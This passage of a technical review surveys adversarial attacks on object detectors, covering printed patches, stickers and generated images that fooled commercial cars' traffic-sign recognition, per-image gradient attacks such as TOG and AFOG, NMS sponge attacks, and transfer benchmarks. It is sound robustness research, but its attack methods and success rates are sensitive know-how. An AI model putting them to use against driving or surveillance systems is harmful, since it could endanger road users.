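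A universal patch, trained separately for each class and tested on new photographs, lowered YOLOv2's mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. A patch fitted to each photograph lowered it from 76.04 to 55.42. A white patch and a patch of random noise caused no drop, so the detector must have lost real objects far from the adversarial patch. The effect is much smaller than the unclipped DPatch results suggested, and YOLOv2 kept almost three quarters of its accuracy.

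Surprisingly, the image-dependent patch did no better than the universal one, most likely because it received less computation. Saha and colleagues ran at most 250 iterations per photograph for the image-dependent patch, but the universal attack made 100 passes through its training photographs, with ten updates per photograph in each pass. For the aeroplane class, which had 68 training photographs, that comes to 68,000 updates. The two attacks also used different sets of photographs.

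Some classes depend on context far more than others. Under the universal patches, aeroplane fell from 79.25 to 29.66 and train from 87.59 to 42.07, while dining table stayed at about 77. The detector may rely on context for aeroplanes and trains because they usually appear with the same surroundings, such as sky or tracks. But cats have no such typical background, and they still lost 36 points.

The strongest evidence that the attack works through context comes from a modified detector. Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with ones that cover a single grid position, so each prediction draws on a smaller part of the image. This version scored 59.55 without a patch and 59.57 with one, but it had lost 17 points of clean accuracy. A milder method, which penalises the detector during training for using features outside an object's box, kept clean accuracy at 76.09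 and raised accuracy under attack to 64.84. YOLOv2 clearly uses an object's surroundings to help recognise it, which is why a distant patch can affect detection.

They also attacked YOLOv2, trained on VOC, on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. The patch lowered the score for cars from 59.0 to 31.8 and for people from 51.7 to 34.2. All of these tests were digital.

### What survives printing

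Printing changes a patch's colours, and the camera then records the patch at an angle, under changing light and with noise. Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam running YOLOv3. It hid objects, including moving ones as long as the patch stayed still, but had less effect on objects farther away. When the patch was at the side of the view, they had to enlarge it to hide distant objects, and the detector still found the ones it detected with the highest confidence. Thys and colleagues report that a printed patch of about 40×40 centimetres worked quite well if the person held it in the right position. Both tests were demonstrations, with no success rates reported.

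*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* directly measures how much effectiveness patches lose when printed. It compares the same patches in digital images and as stickers on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, photographed from half a metre away. The attacks were DPatch and "Robust DPatch", a variant in the ART library that is probably based on Lee and Kolter's method. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the five objects.

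| Attack and detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Robust DPatch, Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Only about a fifth to a quarter of the digital effect remains after printing. At a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the digital DPatch would hide the cup and the potted plant, but the printed one would hide nothing. These patches were weak even before printing because ART's default training is short, and a better-trained patch might keep more of its effect.

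The same experiments suggest that colour is a larger problem than camera noise. The largest change in any pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale, averaged 221 between a digital patch and its print, compared with 75 between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. In another test, a digital patch lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence in a cup from 1.0 to 0.4, but the printed patch left it at 1.0. When a projector shone the patch onto the cup and the attack adjusted the patch using what the camera recorded, the detector missed the cup. A physical patch can therefore work when its training includes the colours that the camera will record.

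Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, similarly conclude that a limited range of colours is not always a handicap, provided that the attack takes it into account from the start. They measured the colours that one printer could produce and restricted their patches to those colours during training. This made the patches weaker against two of four detectors but stronger against three of six segmentation networks.

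Their patches were decals for vehicle roofs, seen from above, and they compared each one with a control patch of the same size. Against the four detectors, the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the attack's success rate. Most of the raw success came from having an object on the roof, whatever its pattern. They detected no effect from the printed decals, but the test was too small to rule one out. Its results are consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%.

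Woo and Lee also tested random patches, and their results confirm that covering an object can greatly impair detection by itself. In digital images, a random patch on the roof lowered mAP from 56.22 to 20.01, and the trained patch lowered it to 5.98. The random patch therefore produced almost three quarters of the trained patch's drop. Woo and Lee nevertheless attribute the drop mainly to the trained pattern, a conclusion that their objectness scores support better than their mAP results do.

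They also compared covering and contextual patches before and after printing. In digital images, strips placed around the car lowered objectness by 86%, more than the 73% for the roof patch. After printing, the roof patch was more effective. For stationary cars in sunlight, filmed from about 40 metres up, average objectness with the roof patch was 25% and 29% of its normal value in two tests, compared with 43% and 75% with the strips. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. Their caption for these results cites another work, so the measurements may not be their own. The results agree with the webcam test, in which the printed patch had less influence the farther it was from the object.

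Other recent tests are more favourable to the attacker. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a printed patch on the chest while a car with a camera approached. The detector missed the person but detected a person holding blank paper with a confidence above 0.9, which rules out simple covering as the cause. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also claims consistently high success for its printed patches in real scenes.

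*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* includes a pilot test of a printed PatchBandit patch against YOLOv5. The patch made the detector label a bottle as a chair in a frontal view and as a television monitor at a slight tilt. On two new bottles, YOLOv5 gave the right label but drew the box in the wrong place, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81. The patch had partly adapted to one particular bottle, but four photographs are too few to establish how often this happens.

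The small number of trials makes these printed tests hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for relying on qualitative demonstrations and on success rates from videos shot under different conditions. It proposes testing with life-sized cardboard figures under fixed laboratory lighting. A screen displays each patch in turn, with a blank image and random noise as controls. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't test printed patches. *AdvScene* (2026) tests one fixed patch in a digital reconstruction of a real place, where the viewpoint can change while everything else stays the same. It argues that averaging over transformations helps attackers make better patches but doesn't settle how to evaluate them.

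### Printed signs and commercial cars

A car's traffic-sign recognition is a harder target, because the attacker doesn't know the model and the driver sees only the system's final decision. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the detector. They chose these attacks because the original papers had shown that each transfers to other models in the physical world. They computed each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, and drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past the altered signs on an empty rooftop car park.

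Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign. Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both used the stop sign and the same car, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to other models.

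Errors in reproducing the attacks are an unlikely cause, because the reproduced versions matched or nearly matched their published success rates on the models they were made for. The difference in how the studies count success matters more. The original papers count the video frames in which the detector misses the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues count whole drives past it. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after passing its location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment of the approach, while one that makes the car detect a false sign has to work only once.

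They turned this into a simple model. Divide the approach into m segments, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let p be the attack's success rate in each segment. The chances of success for the whole approach are

hiding a sign: pᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the first is 3.1% and the second is 96.9%. The table shows results for printed stop signs filmed outdoors, using a more detailed version of the model with a separate success rate for each range of distances. The transfer columns are averages over six detectors.

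| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, frames | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The model multiplies the segment success rates together, which assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. A sticker that fools the detector at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to fool it at 15 metres too, so the true rates for a whole approach may be higher than the calculated ones.

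Memory can't fully explain the failures on real cars, because all six attacks also failed in every run on the one car of the four that did not store signs in memory. Its detector may differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the stickers to transfer. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, so the true share is probably smaller.

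Attacks that create a false sign have done much better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs but most people don't. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a real sign in the pictures, compared with 90% for genuine signs. On a sunny afternoon, the printed pictures fooled the sign recognition of two commercial cars in 97% of drives, with ten drives per scenario. The cars displayed a false speed limit of 5 km/h or a false "Children Crossing" sign. In separate tests with a research detector, a false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night.

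The high success rate fits the prediction that false signs are easier to create than real ones are to hide, but success also depends on the attack. Ma and colleagues tested SIB's version of a false stop sign in digital images. It fooled YOLOv3, the model it was made for, in 98.6% of cases, but fooled five of seven other detectors in fewer than 5%. Wang and colleagues had estimated a 64.2% chance that the same kind of SIB attack would succeed on an unfamiliar detector at least once during an approach. In Ma and colleagues' driving simulation, SIB's false sign never made the car stop in ten runs, because the detector recognised it only when the car was too close to react.

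## 2020 to 2026: per-image attacks on regression-based and transformer-based detectors

An attacker who can edit the image file can compute a new perturbation for every image, without accounting for printing, distance or viewing angle. DAG and RAP do this, but both work on region proposals, and UEA attacked SSD300 only by transfer. TOG, which Chow and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes its perturbation directly on regression-based detectors such as YOLOv3 and SSD.

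### TOG keeps the detector's loss and changes the annotation

TOG stands for targeted adversarial objectness gradient. Like DPatch, it uses the detector's training loss and a list of boxes that the attacker supplies, but it updates the whole image with the basic iterative method:

x′ₙ₊₁ = Clip( x′ₙ ± α · sign( ∇ₓ J(x′ₙ, y) ) )

J is again the detector's loss. The list y and the sign of the step determine what kind of error the attack causes:

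| Form of TOG | List of boxes, y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | The detector's output on the clean image | Raise |
| Vanishing | Empty | Lower |
| Fabrication | Empty | Raise |
| Mislabelling | The same boxes with wrong class names | Lower |

For mislabelling, the attacker can choose the class the detector ranks second for each object, or the one it ranks last.

TOG doesn't require proposals. In figures collected by Yahn and colleagues, it lowers YOLOv3 from 83.43 to 0.56 mAP and SSD300 from 76.11 to 0.86 mAP, changing no pixel value by more than about 8. UEA, which didn't use SSD300's gradients, lowered that detector to 20 mAP. DAG can match or beat TOG where both apply. With pixel changes limited to 8 for both attacks, Zhou and colleagues measured Faster R-CNN at 8.90 mAP under TOG and 3.36 under DAG on COCO photographs, and found nearly equal scores on VOC.

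Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented TOG in another software framework and compared its variants after one step and after ten steps, with a budget of 10. The table gives mAP on COCO.

| Detector | Clean images | Untargeted, 1 step | Untargeted, 10 steps | Vanishing, 1 step | Vanishing, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 52.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 58.1 | 48.3 | 25.8 | 44.8 | 40.2 |

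The vanishing attack does more damage than the untargeted attack after one step, but far less after ten. The slopes of their objectness losses may explain this. For a box with an objectness score of 0.95, the vanishing loss is −log(1 − 0.95), and its slope with respect to the raw score has magnitude 0.95. The untargeted loss is −log(0.95), and its slope has magnitude 0.05. Confident detections therefore have little influence on the first untargeted step, but their slope grows as their scores fall. The untargeted attack also disturbs labels and box positions, while the vanishing attack does not.

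mAP may also understate the vanishing attack, since it barely registers lower scores that leave the detections in the same order.

### From one YOLOv3 to another

TOG's success depends heavily on having access to the exact network it attacks. Winter and colleagues tested perturbations that work on the YOLOv3 in TOG's code against the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used detector library.

| Attack | mAP, TOG's YOLOv3 | mAP, MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
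|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Mislabelling, second-ranked class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, last-ranked class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack leaves the first network with 2% of its accuracy and the second with 78%. MMDetection's version isn't robust in itself, since Nguyen and colleagues brought it down to 21.7 in ten steps by using its gradients. The two networks share a design but differ in their weights, and possibly in their training data and in how they resize images. Winter and colleagues don't separate the effects of these differences.

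TOG largely fails to transfer even to another copy of the same design, which should be easier than transferring from YOLOv3 to SSD. A white-box score close to zero shows that a damaging perturbation exists for one set of weights. An attacker who knows only that the target is a YOLOv3 could still be far from finding a perturbation that works.

### Attacks on non-maximum suppression

NMS is a fixed rule with no learned parameters. An attacker can still affect its output by changing the boxes and scores that the network passes to it.

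Daedalus (2021) raises the confidence of the detected boxes and lowers the IoU between each pair, largely by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two 100×100 boxes on the same dog have centres 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.45 deletes one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 10×10 and leaves the centres in place, they no longer touch and NMS keeps both. Doing this to thousands of candidate boxes fills the output with false detections.

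Phantom Sponges (2023), a universal whole-image attack, uses the same weakness to slow the detector. Its loss increases the number of boxes that reach NMS, reduces their overlap, and is meant to preserve detections of real objects so that the output still looks normal.

The delay comes from the number of comparisons NMS makes. If 1,000 boxes of one class all overlap heavily, NMS keeps the highest-scoring one, compares it with the other 999 and deletes those. If none of them overlap, NMS has to compare every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons. Capping the number of boxes that enter NMS would limit the delay, but false boxes with high scores could then keep real ones out.

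NMS works well on clean images because a trained detector's surplus boxes usually overlap. The attacks create surplus boxes that don't overlap, so NMS keeps them even though it is working as designed. Retraining the network can make such boxes harder to produce, but NMS will still keep any that remain.

Winter and colleagues included Phantom Sponges in their benchmark but measured only its effect on accuracy, not the delay it is mainly meant to cause. The attack, trained on YOLOv3, lowered that detector's mAP by 16.0% and DETR's by 18.4%. DETR is a transformer-based detector that predicts its final boxes directly, with no NMS step, so its loss of accuracy must come from the perturbation disturbing the network itself.

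### Three attacks designed to transfer

CAA (context-aware attack, 2022) and EBAD (ensemble-based black-box attack on dense prediction, 2023) both try to make a detector mislabel objects, and both compute each perturbation on several source detectors together. With M sources, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

L = Σₘ αₘ Lₘ(x + δ), with weights αₘ that add up to 1

A perturbation that works on several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. DAG used the same idea, but it computed a separate perturbation for each network and then added them.

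CAA also changes the context by altering the labels of "helper" objects near the one under attack, which it chooses using statistics on which objects tend to appear together. An attacker who wants the detector to label a car as a boat would also make it label neighbouring objects as things found near boats.

EBAD adjusts the weights αₘ by querying the target and reading its loss after each attempt. Ordinary users of a detector can't do this, because a finished system returns boxes and scores but no loss. Winter and colleagues therefore call EBAD a grey-box attack, while Nguyen and colleagues class it as black-box.

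OSFD (object-aware significant feature distortion, 2024), like UEA, attacks the features inside the network. It suppresses the features that matter most for detecting an object and amplifies those around them, which creates false detections. It also transforms the image while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation depends less on one exact input.

### The 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues tested these attacks on seven detectors trained on COCO, using the VOC 2007 test photographs and an IoU threshold of 0.5. The detectors include FCOS and YOLOX, which are regression-based and use no anchors; Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN; DETR; and DINO, a more recent relative of DETR. Mask R-CNN and DINO both have Swin transformer backbones, and DINO uses the large version, Swin-L.

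The table gives the clean mAP, then the percentage of it that each attack removes. CAA and EBAD both use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as sources and set ε to 30. EBAD also queries YOLOv3. The OSFD columns are labeled with the detector that supplied the gradients.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD, YOLOv3 | OSFD, Faster R-CNN | OSFD, Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
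| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

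CAA and EBAD are strong against the detectors they are computed on and much weaker against others. They harm YOLOX less than Phantom Sponges does, even though they fit a perturbation to each image and Phantom Sponges uses the same one for all images. By contrast, OSFD computed on YOLOv3 alone removes at least 84% of the accuracy of every other detector except DINO, which loses 27.3%. Its maximum change to any pixel is the smallest in the benchmark, but that doesn't make it the least visible attack.

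OSFD's success supports the idea behind UEA, that disrupting features transfers better than attacking a detector's final outputs. But the benchmark doesn't isolate that cause, because OSFD also transforms its images during the attack and accepts any error, while CAA and EBAD aim for mislabelling. A mislabelling attack can achieve its goal and still leave more of the mAP intact than an attack that accepts any error.

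Two additional scores help to separate these effects. Winter and colleagues calculate AP with all classes merged into one, which ignores wrong labels, and also the share of true objects that the detector both locates and labels correctly. Under EBAD, YOLOv3 loses 51.0% of its correctly labelled objects but only 19.5% of its merged-class AP, as one would expect when boxes stay in place and labels change. Under OSFD, YOLOv3 still locates and labels 25.6% of the objects, yet its merged-class AP is only 5.2. Many false boxes must rank above the correct ones. (The table with these two scores repeats the same row for FCOS and Mask R-CNN, so at least one of those rows is wrong.)

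The paper concludes that attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but in its results only DINO resists every attack. DETR uses a transformer to predict boxes, and OSFD removes about nine tenths of its accuracy. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone and loses 85.5% of its accuracy to OSFD images generated on YOLOv3, a convolutional network. YOLOX, which is also convolutional, resists CAA and EBAD far better than DETR does. Using a transformer therefore doesn't explain which detectors resist the attacks. DINO differs from the other six detectors in several ways, including the size of its backbone.

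Even for DINO, the damage depends on which model was used to craft the attack. OSFD crafted on Mask R-CNN cuts DINO's mAP by 40.2%, to about 54, compared with the 27.3% drop that Winter and colleagues emphasise. The attack may have transferred better because Mask R-CNN's Swin-T backbone is a smaller model from the same family as DINO's. DINO still locates and labels 79% of the objects under this attack, compared with 97% on clean images, which suggests that much of the lost mAP comes from false detections.

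### AFOG and the resizing test

Yahn and colleagues designed AFOG (attention-focused offensive gradient) to attack transformers directly. Like untargeted TOG, it treats the detector's clean output as the correct answer and uses gradients to disrupt both the boxes and the labels. In addition to the perturbation P, it learns an attention map A with one weight per pixel. The altered image is

x′ = Clip( x + A ∘ P )

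The weights in A start at 1 everywhere, the values in P start as random noise, and the attack updates both for ten steps. With a budget of 8, a P value of 4 and a weight of 1.5 change the pixel by 6. A P value of 7 with the same weight would give 10.5, which Clip cuts to 8. With a weight of 0.3, that P value of 7 would change the pixel by only 2.1.

They attacked twelve transformer-based detectors on COCO with a budget of about 8. AFOG also has a vanishing form, which uses an empty list as TOG does, and a fabrication form, which treats even low-confidence boxes as certain objects. Five of the twelve show the range of results:

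| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | Vanishing form | Fabrication form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

With the same budget and number of steps, DETA keeps 41% of its accuracy under the general attack but only 6% under the vanishing form. Testing only the general attack could therefore make DETA look more robust than it is.

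Most of AFOG's damage comes from following the gradient of the loss, and a smaller part comes from the attention map. Adding the map lowers the detectors' scores under attack by a further 15.1% on average, and by 30.6% on the InternImage detector. AFOG lowers InternImage's score from 56.9 to 7.3, so without the map the score would still fall to about 10. In the failed attacks that Yahn and colleagues examined, the map had often highlighted the wrong part of the image, and the detector still found the main object.

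AFOG's reported improvement of up to 83% over earlier attacks needs a similar correction. On Swin-L, AFOG reduces mAP to 7.3, while the next best attack, GHFD, reduces it to 42.3. But AFOG uses the target's gradients, while GHFD transfers its perturbations from Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv3, where TOG also uses the target's gradients, TOG does slightly better than AFOG.

The same comparison includes the older DAG and UEA attacks, transferred from Faster R-CNN with a budget of about 16. DETR scores 28.6 under DAG and 28.5 under UEA, and Swin-L scores 50.7 under both. UEA's large advantage over DAG on SSD300 disappears on these transformers, which fits the suspicion that the advantage came largely from the backbone SSD300 shared with UEA's source.

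Winter and colleagues considered AFOG for their benchmark but rejected it. They ran it on DETR with a budget of 30, almost four times the original. DETR's mAP was 13.23 when they tested the altered images at the size AFOG had used. It rose to 66.56, or 83% of DETR's clean score, when they first resized the same images to the photographs' original dimensions.

Resizing can cancel a perturbation because it averages neighbouring pixels. If an attack changes four adjacent values by +30, −30, −30 and +30, shrinking the image by half replaces them with one value and the changes cancel. A change of +30 to all four would survive. AFOG computes its perturbation after the software has resized the photograph, so its loss doesn't favour changes that survive another resizing. Differences in image size might also partly explain why TOG failed to carry over between the two versions of YOLOv3.

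The disagreement is mostly about what access an attacker has. Someone who can replace the pixels right before they enter the network can use AFOG as published, but someone who uploads a photograph can't, because the system will resize it. Winter and colleagues are right that AFOG isn't a practical attack in that setting, but their test doesn't show that DETR resists such attacks, because an attacker could include the resizing in the optimisation, as patch attacks do with rotation and changes of scale. OSFD also resizes images while it computes a perturbation, and running the same before-and-after test on it would show whether AFOG is unusually fragile.

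### Is DINO robust, or has it only avoided a direct attack?

No attack in the benchmark used DINO's gradients. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains DINO's good results. They attribute the omission to the published code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD, which relies on older versions of MMDetection that don't include DINO. The benchmark therefore measures how well perturbations made using other detectors transfer to DINO, not how robust DINO is to attacks that target it directly.

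Yahn and colleagues ran the missing test. AFOG lowers the accuracy of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3, and the vanishing form lowers it to 2.4. They used a different implementation and weights, and COCO instead of VOC, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's. But a detector that was robust by design should not lose 87% of its accuracy to a change of 8 per pixel value. The large backbone also offers little protection, since DINO with ResNet-50 loses a similar share.

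Results from NumbOD, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, support the same conclusion. For each object, NumbOD selects the predicted boxes that fit best, pulls their corners towards the top-left corner of the image, and lowers the true class score while raising the background score. It also concentrates the perturbation in the image's fine texture rather than its broad shapes. With a perturbation budget of 8, it lowers the score of Deformable DETR, another relative of DETR, from 60.79 to 1.69 on COCO. None of the nine detectors tested scores above 5.5 on COCO under attack.

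Those nine include Sparse R-CNN. Zhou and colleagues say TOG can't attack this detector because it has neither an RPN nor anchors. That may be true of TOG's published code, but the method needs only a loss and its gradients, and AFOG's results on DETR show that such an attack works without an RPN or anchors.

DINO's resistance to transfer still hinders an attacker who has no access to its weights. It offers less protection to a system that uses a publicly available copy, because the attacker can download the same one. It is unclear how well it protects a company that has trained its own DINO on its own photographs. Computing OSFD perturbations on one DINO and testing them on another with different weights would address this. The 40.2% drop caused by perturbations computed on Mask R-CNN suggests that those from a more similar model could do considerably more harm.

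### Detectors that accept text queries

GLIP and Grounding DINO are detectors trained on images paired with text, so a user can type the names of the objects to look for. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well EBAD transfers to them. They computed perturbations with a budget of 10, using either two detectors (Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3) or four (adding SSD and FCOS). In both cases, EBAD queried another detector, RetinaNet. The table gives the percentage drop in mAP on COCO.

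| Detector | Random noise | Two sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32 | 15.14 | 23.29 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.54 | 16.61 | 25.47 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 3.26 | 7.07 | 10.47 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.94 | 4.26 | 6.33 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.91 | 5.82 | 9.14 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45 | 4.12 | 6.06 |

With two source detectors, EBAD does only about twice as much damage to the text-query detectors as random noise. Using four works better on every detector. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP in the pair lowered the accuracy of Grounding DINO with a Swin-T backbone by 7.95%, a larger drop than the original pair caused but smaller than the drop from the four ordinary detectors. The number of sources and their variety changed together, so it isn't clear which matters more.

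Accuracy falls most on small objects. With four sources, Grounding DINO with Swin-B loses 14.19% of its accuracy on objects smaller than 32×32 pixels, but 3.46% on those larger than 96×96. Small objects may be more sensitive to any disturbance, and Nguyen and colleagues don't rule this out because they don't break down the noise results by size.

These modest drops are weak evidence of robustness, because EBAD is weak even when it uses the target's gradients. In a separate test on 500 photographs, EBAD computed on GLIP lowered GLIP's accuracy by 14.85%. EBAD computed on DETR lowered DETR's accuracy by 8.01%, slightly less than a perturbation computed on RetinaNet did. Nguyen and colleagues count DETR among the more robust detectors on the basis of such results, but AFOG removes 90% of DETR's accuracy with a smaller perturbation budget and the same number of steps. Testing GLIP or Grounding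 DINO with an attack like AFOG would be more informative, as would changing the text, since all these experiments altered only the photograph.

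## How much computation each kind of attack needs

Whether a trained attack (DPatch or UEA) or a per-image attack (DAG, RAP or TOG) needs less computation depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter.

### Fixed cost, cost per image and the break-even point

Let F be the one-off cost of training, c the cost of altering one image, and N the number of images. The total cost is

T = F + cN

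Suppose attack 1 has the lower fixed cost and attack 2 the lower cost per image. The two cost the same when the number of images is

N* = (F₂ − F₁) / (c₁ − c₂)

Attack 1 is cheaper below N*, and attack 2 is cheaper above it.

DAG needs no training, so its F is zero. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* reports a c of 9.3 seconds for DAG and 0.01 seconds for UEA. It gives no training time for UEA, so UEA's F has to be estimated by counting steps. A step is one forward pass of an image through the detector and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

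Liu and colleagues used about 200,000 steps to train each DPatch. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* reports averages of 47.05 and 41.42 steps per image for DAG. At those rates, DAG could alter about 4,250 to 4,830 images in 200,000 steps, close to the whole VOC 2007 test set of 4,952. UEA trains for about 30,000 steps, in six passes over 5,011 photographs. DAG would need that many steps to alter about 640 to 730 images.

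The table compares totals for four workloads, using 41.42 steps per image for DAG and ten for TOG. An hour of video at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames.

| Attack | 1 image | 100 images | VOC 2007 test set | One hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 41 | 4,100 | 205,000 | 3.7 million |
| TOG | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 900,000 |
| UEA | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 34,000 |
| DPatch | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

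Counting training, UEA uses less computation than TOG only beyond about 3,000 images, and DPatch only beyond 20,000. Both thresholds are lower when the comparison is with DAG.

Once trained, UEA needs 1 second to attack a 100-frame video, or 30 seconds at the slower of its reported rates, while DAG needs 930 seconds. But if DAG used its usual 41 steps per frame in the test by Wei and colleagues, each step took about 0.22 seconds, and training UEA's generator for 30,000 steps at that speed would take nearly two hours. An attacker with a single 100-frame video and no trained generator would therefore finish sooner with DAG.

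On these assumptions, UEA needs less total computation than DAG after about 730 frames, or 29 seconds of video. A UEA training step probably takes more computation than a DAG step because it also runs the generator and the discriminator. If it takes three times as much, UEA needs about 2,200 frames to overtake DAG, which is less than a minute and a half of video.

Attackers may have to do the computation F more than once. Lee and Kolter used five training runs per patch, a total of 1.5 million steps. DAG could alter more than 30,000 images in that many steps. Some DPatch target classes also work much less well than others, so an attacker might have to try several. If the owner replaces the detector, the attacker may have to train again, and N then counts only the images altered before the replacement.

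### Why steps and seconds are rough measures

The computation per step can vary even within one attack, as in DAG, where later steps need less because fewer proposals are still active. The DPatch figures are based on an assumed batch size of one image, and larger batches would need more computation. The attacks also ran on different backbones. The DAG paper reports the number of steps but not the running time, and the UEA paper reports running time in seconds without naming the hardware.

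The time TOG takes depends on the set-up. Chow and colleagues ran ten steps on YOLOv3 in about 0.95 seconds with an RTX 2080 SUPER graphics card, while Nguyen and colleagues took 0.85 seconds with an older GTX 1080. On Faster R-CNN, Chow and colleagues were faster, taking 1.54 seconds compared with 3.86 for Nguyen and colleagues. The two teams used different software and, for Faster R-CNN, different backbones. A twofold difference in timings from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is faster.

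The published times for DAG vary even more. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Xu and colleagues in which DAG and RAP took from one minute to more than ten minutes per image, with 50 to 100 steps each. Even at the fastest rate in that range, 100 steps in one minute, each step would take 0.6 seconds, almost three times the estimate from the UEA paper. Xu and colleagues used a proprietary video, and larger frames might explain part of the difference.

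### Four attacks on the same machine

Chow and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, running UEA, TOG, RAP and DAG against one Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone on all 4,952 VOC test photographs, with the same graphics card. They then gave the altered images to four regression-based detectors. The table shows the mAP of each detector and the time each attack added per image, excluding 0.14 seconds for detection.

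| Attack | Added seconds | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.37 | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 |
| UEA | 0.03 | 18.07 | 51.92 | 31.88 | 47.08 | 47.66 |
| TOG | 1.54 | 2.64 | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 |
| RAP | 3.90 | 4.78 | 81.80 | 69.45 | 75.77 | 76.84 |
| DAG | 7.85 | 3.56 | 81.21 | 70.37 | 75.15 | 78.38 |

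UEA is about 260 times faster than DAG here and 930 times faster in Wei and colleagues' test. Neither ratio includes the time spent training the generator.

TOG damages Faster R-CNN slightly more than DAG does, in a fifth of the time. Chow and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the number of steps, which was ten for TOG and more than 30 for RAP and DAG. If DAG took its usual 41 steps, each took about 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.15 for TOG, so most of the saving came from taking fewer steps. The extra steps do have a benefit, because Chow and colleagues found that DAG and RAP distort the image much less than TOG.

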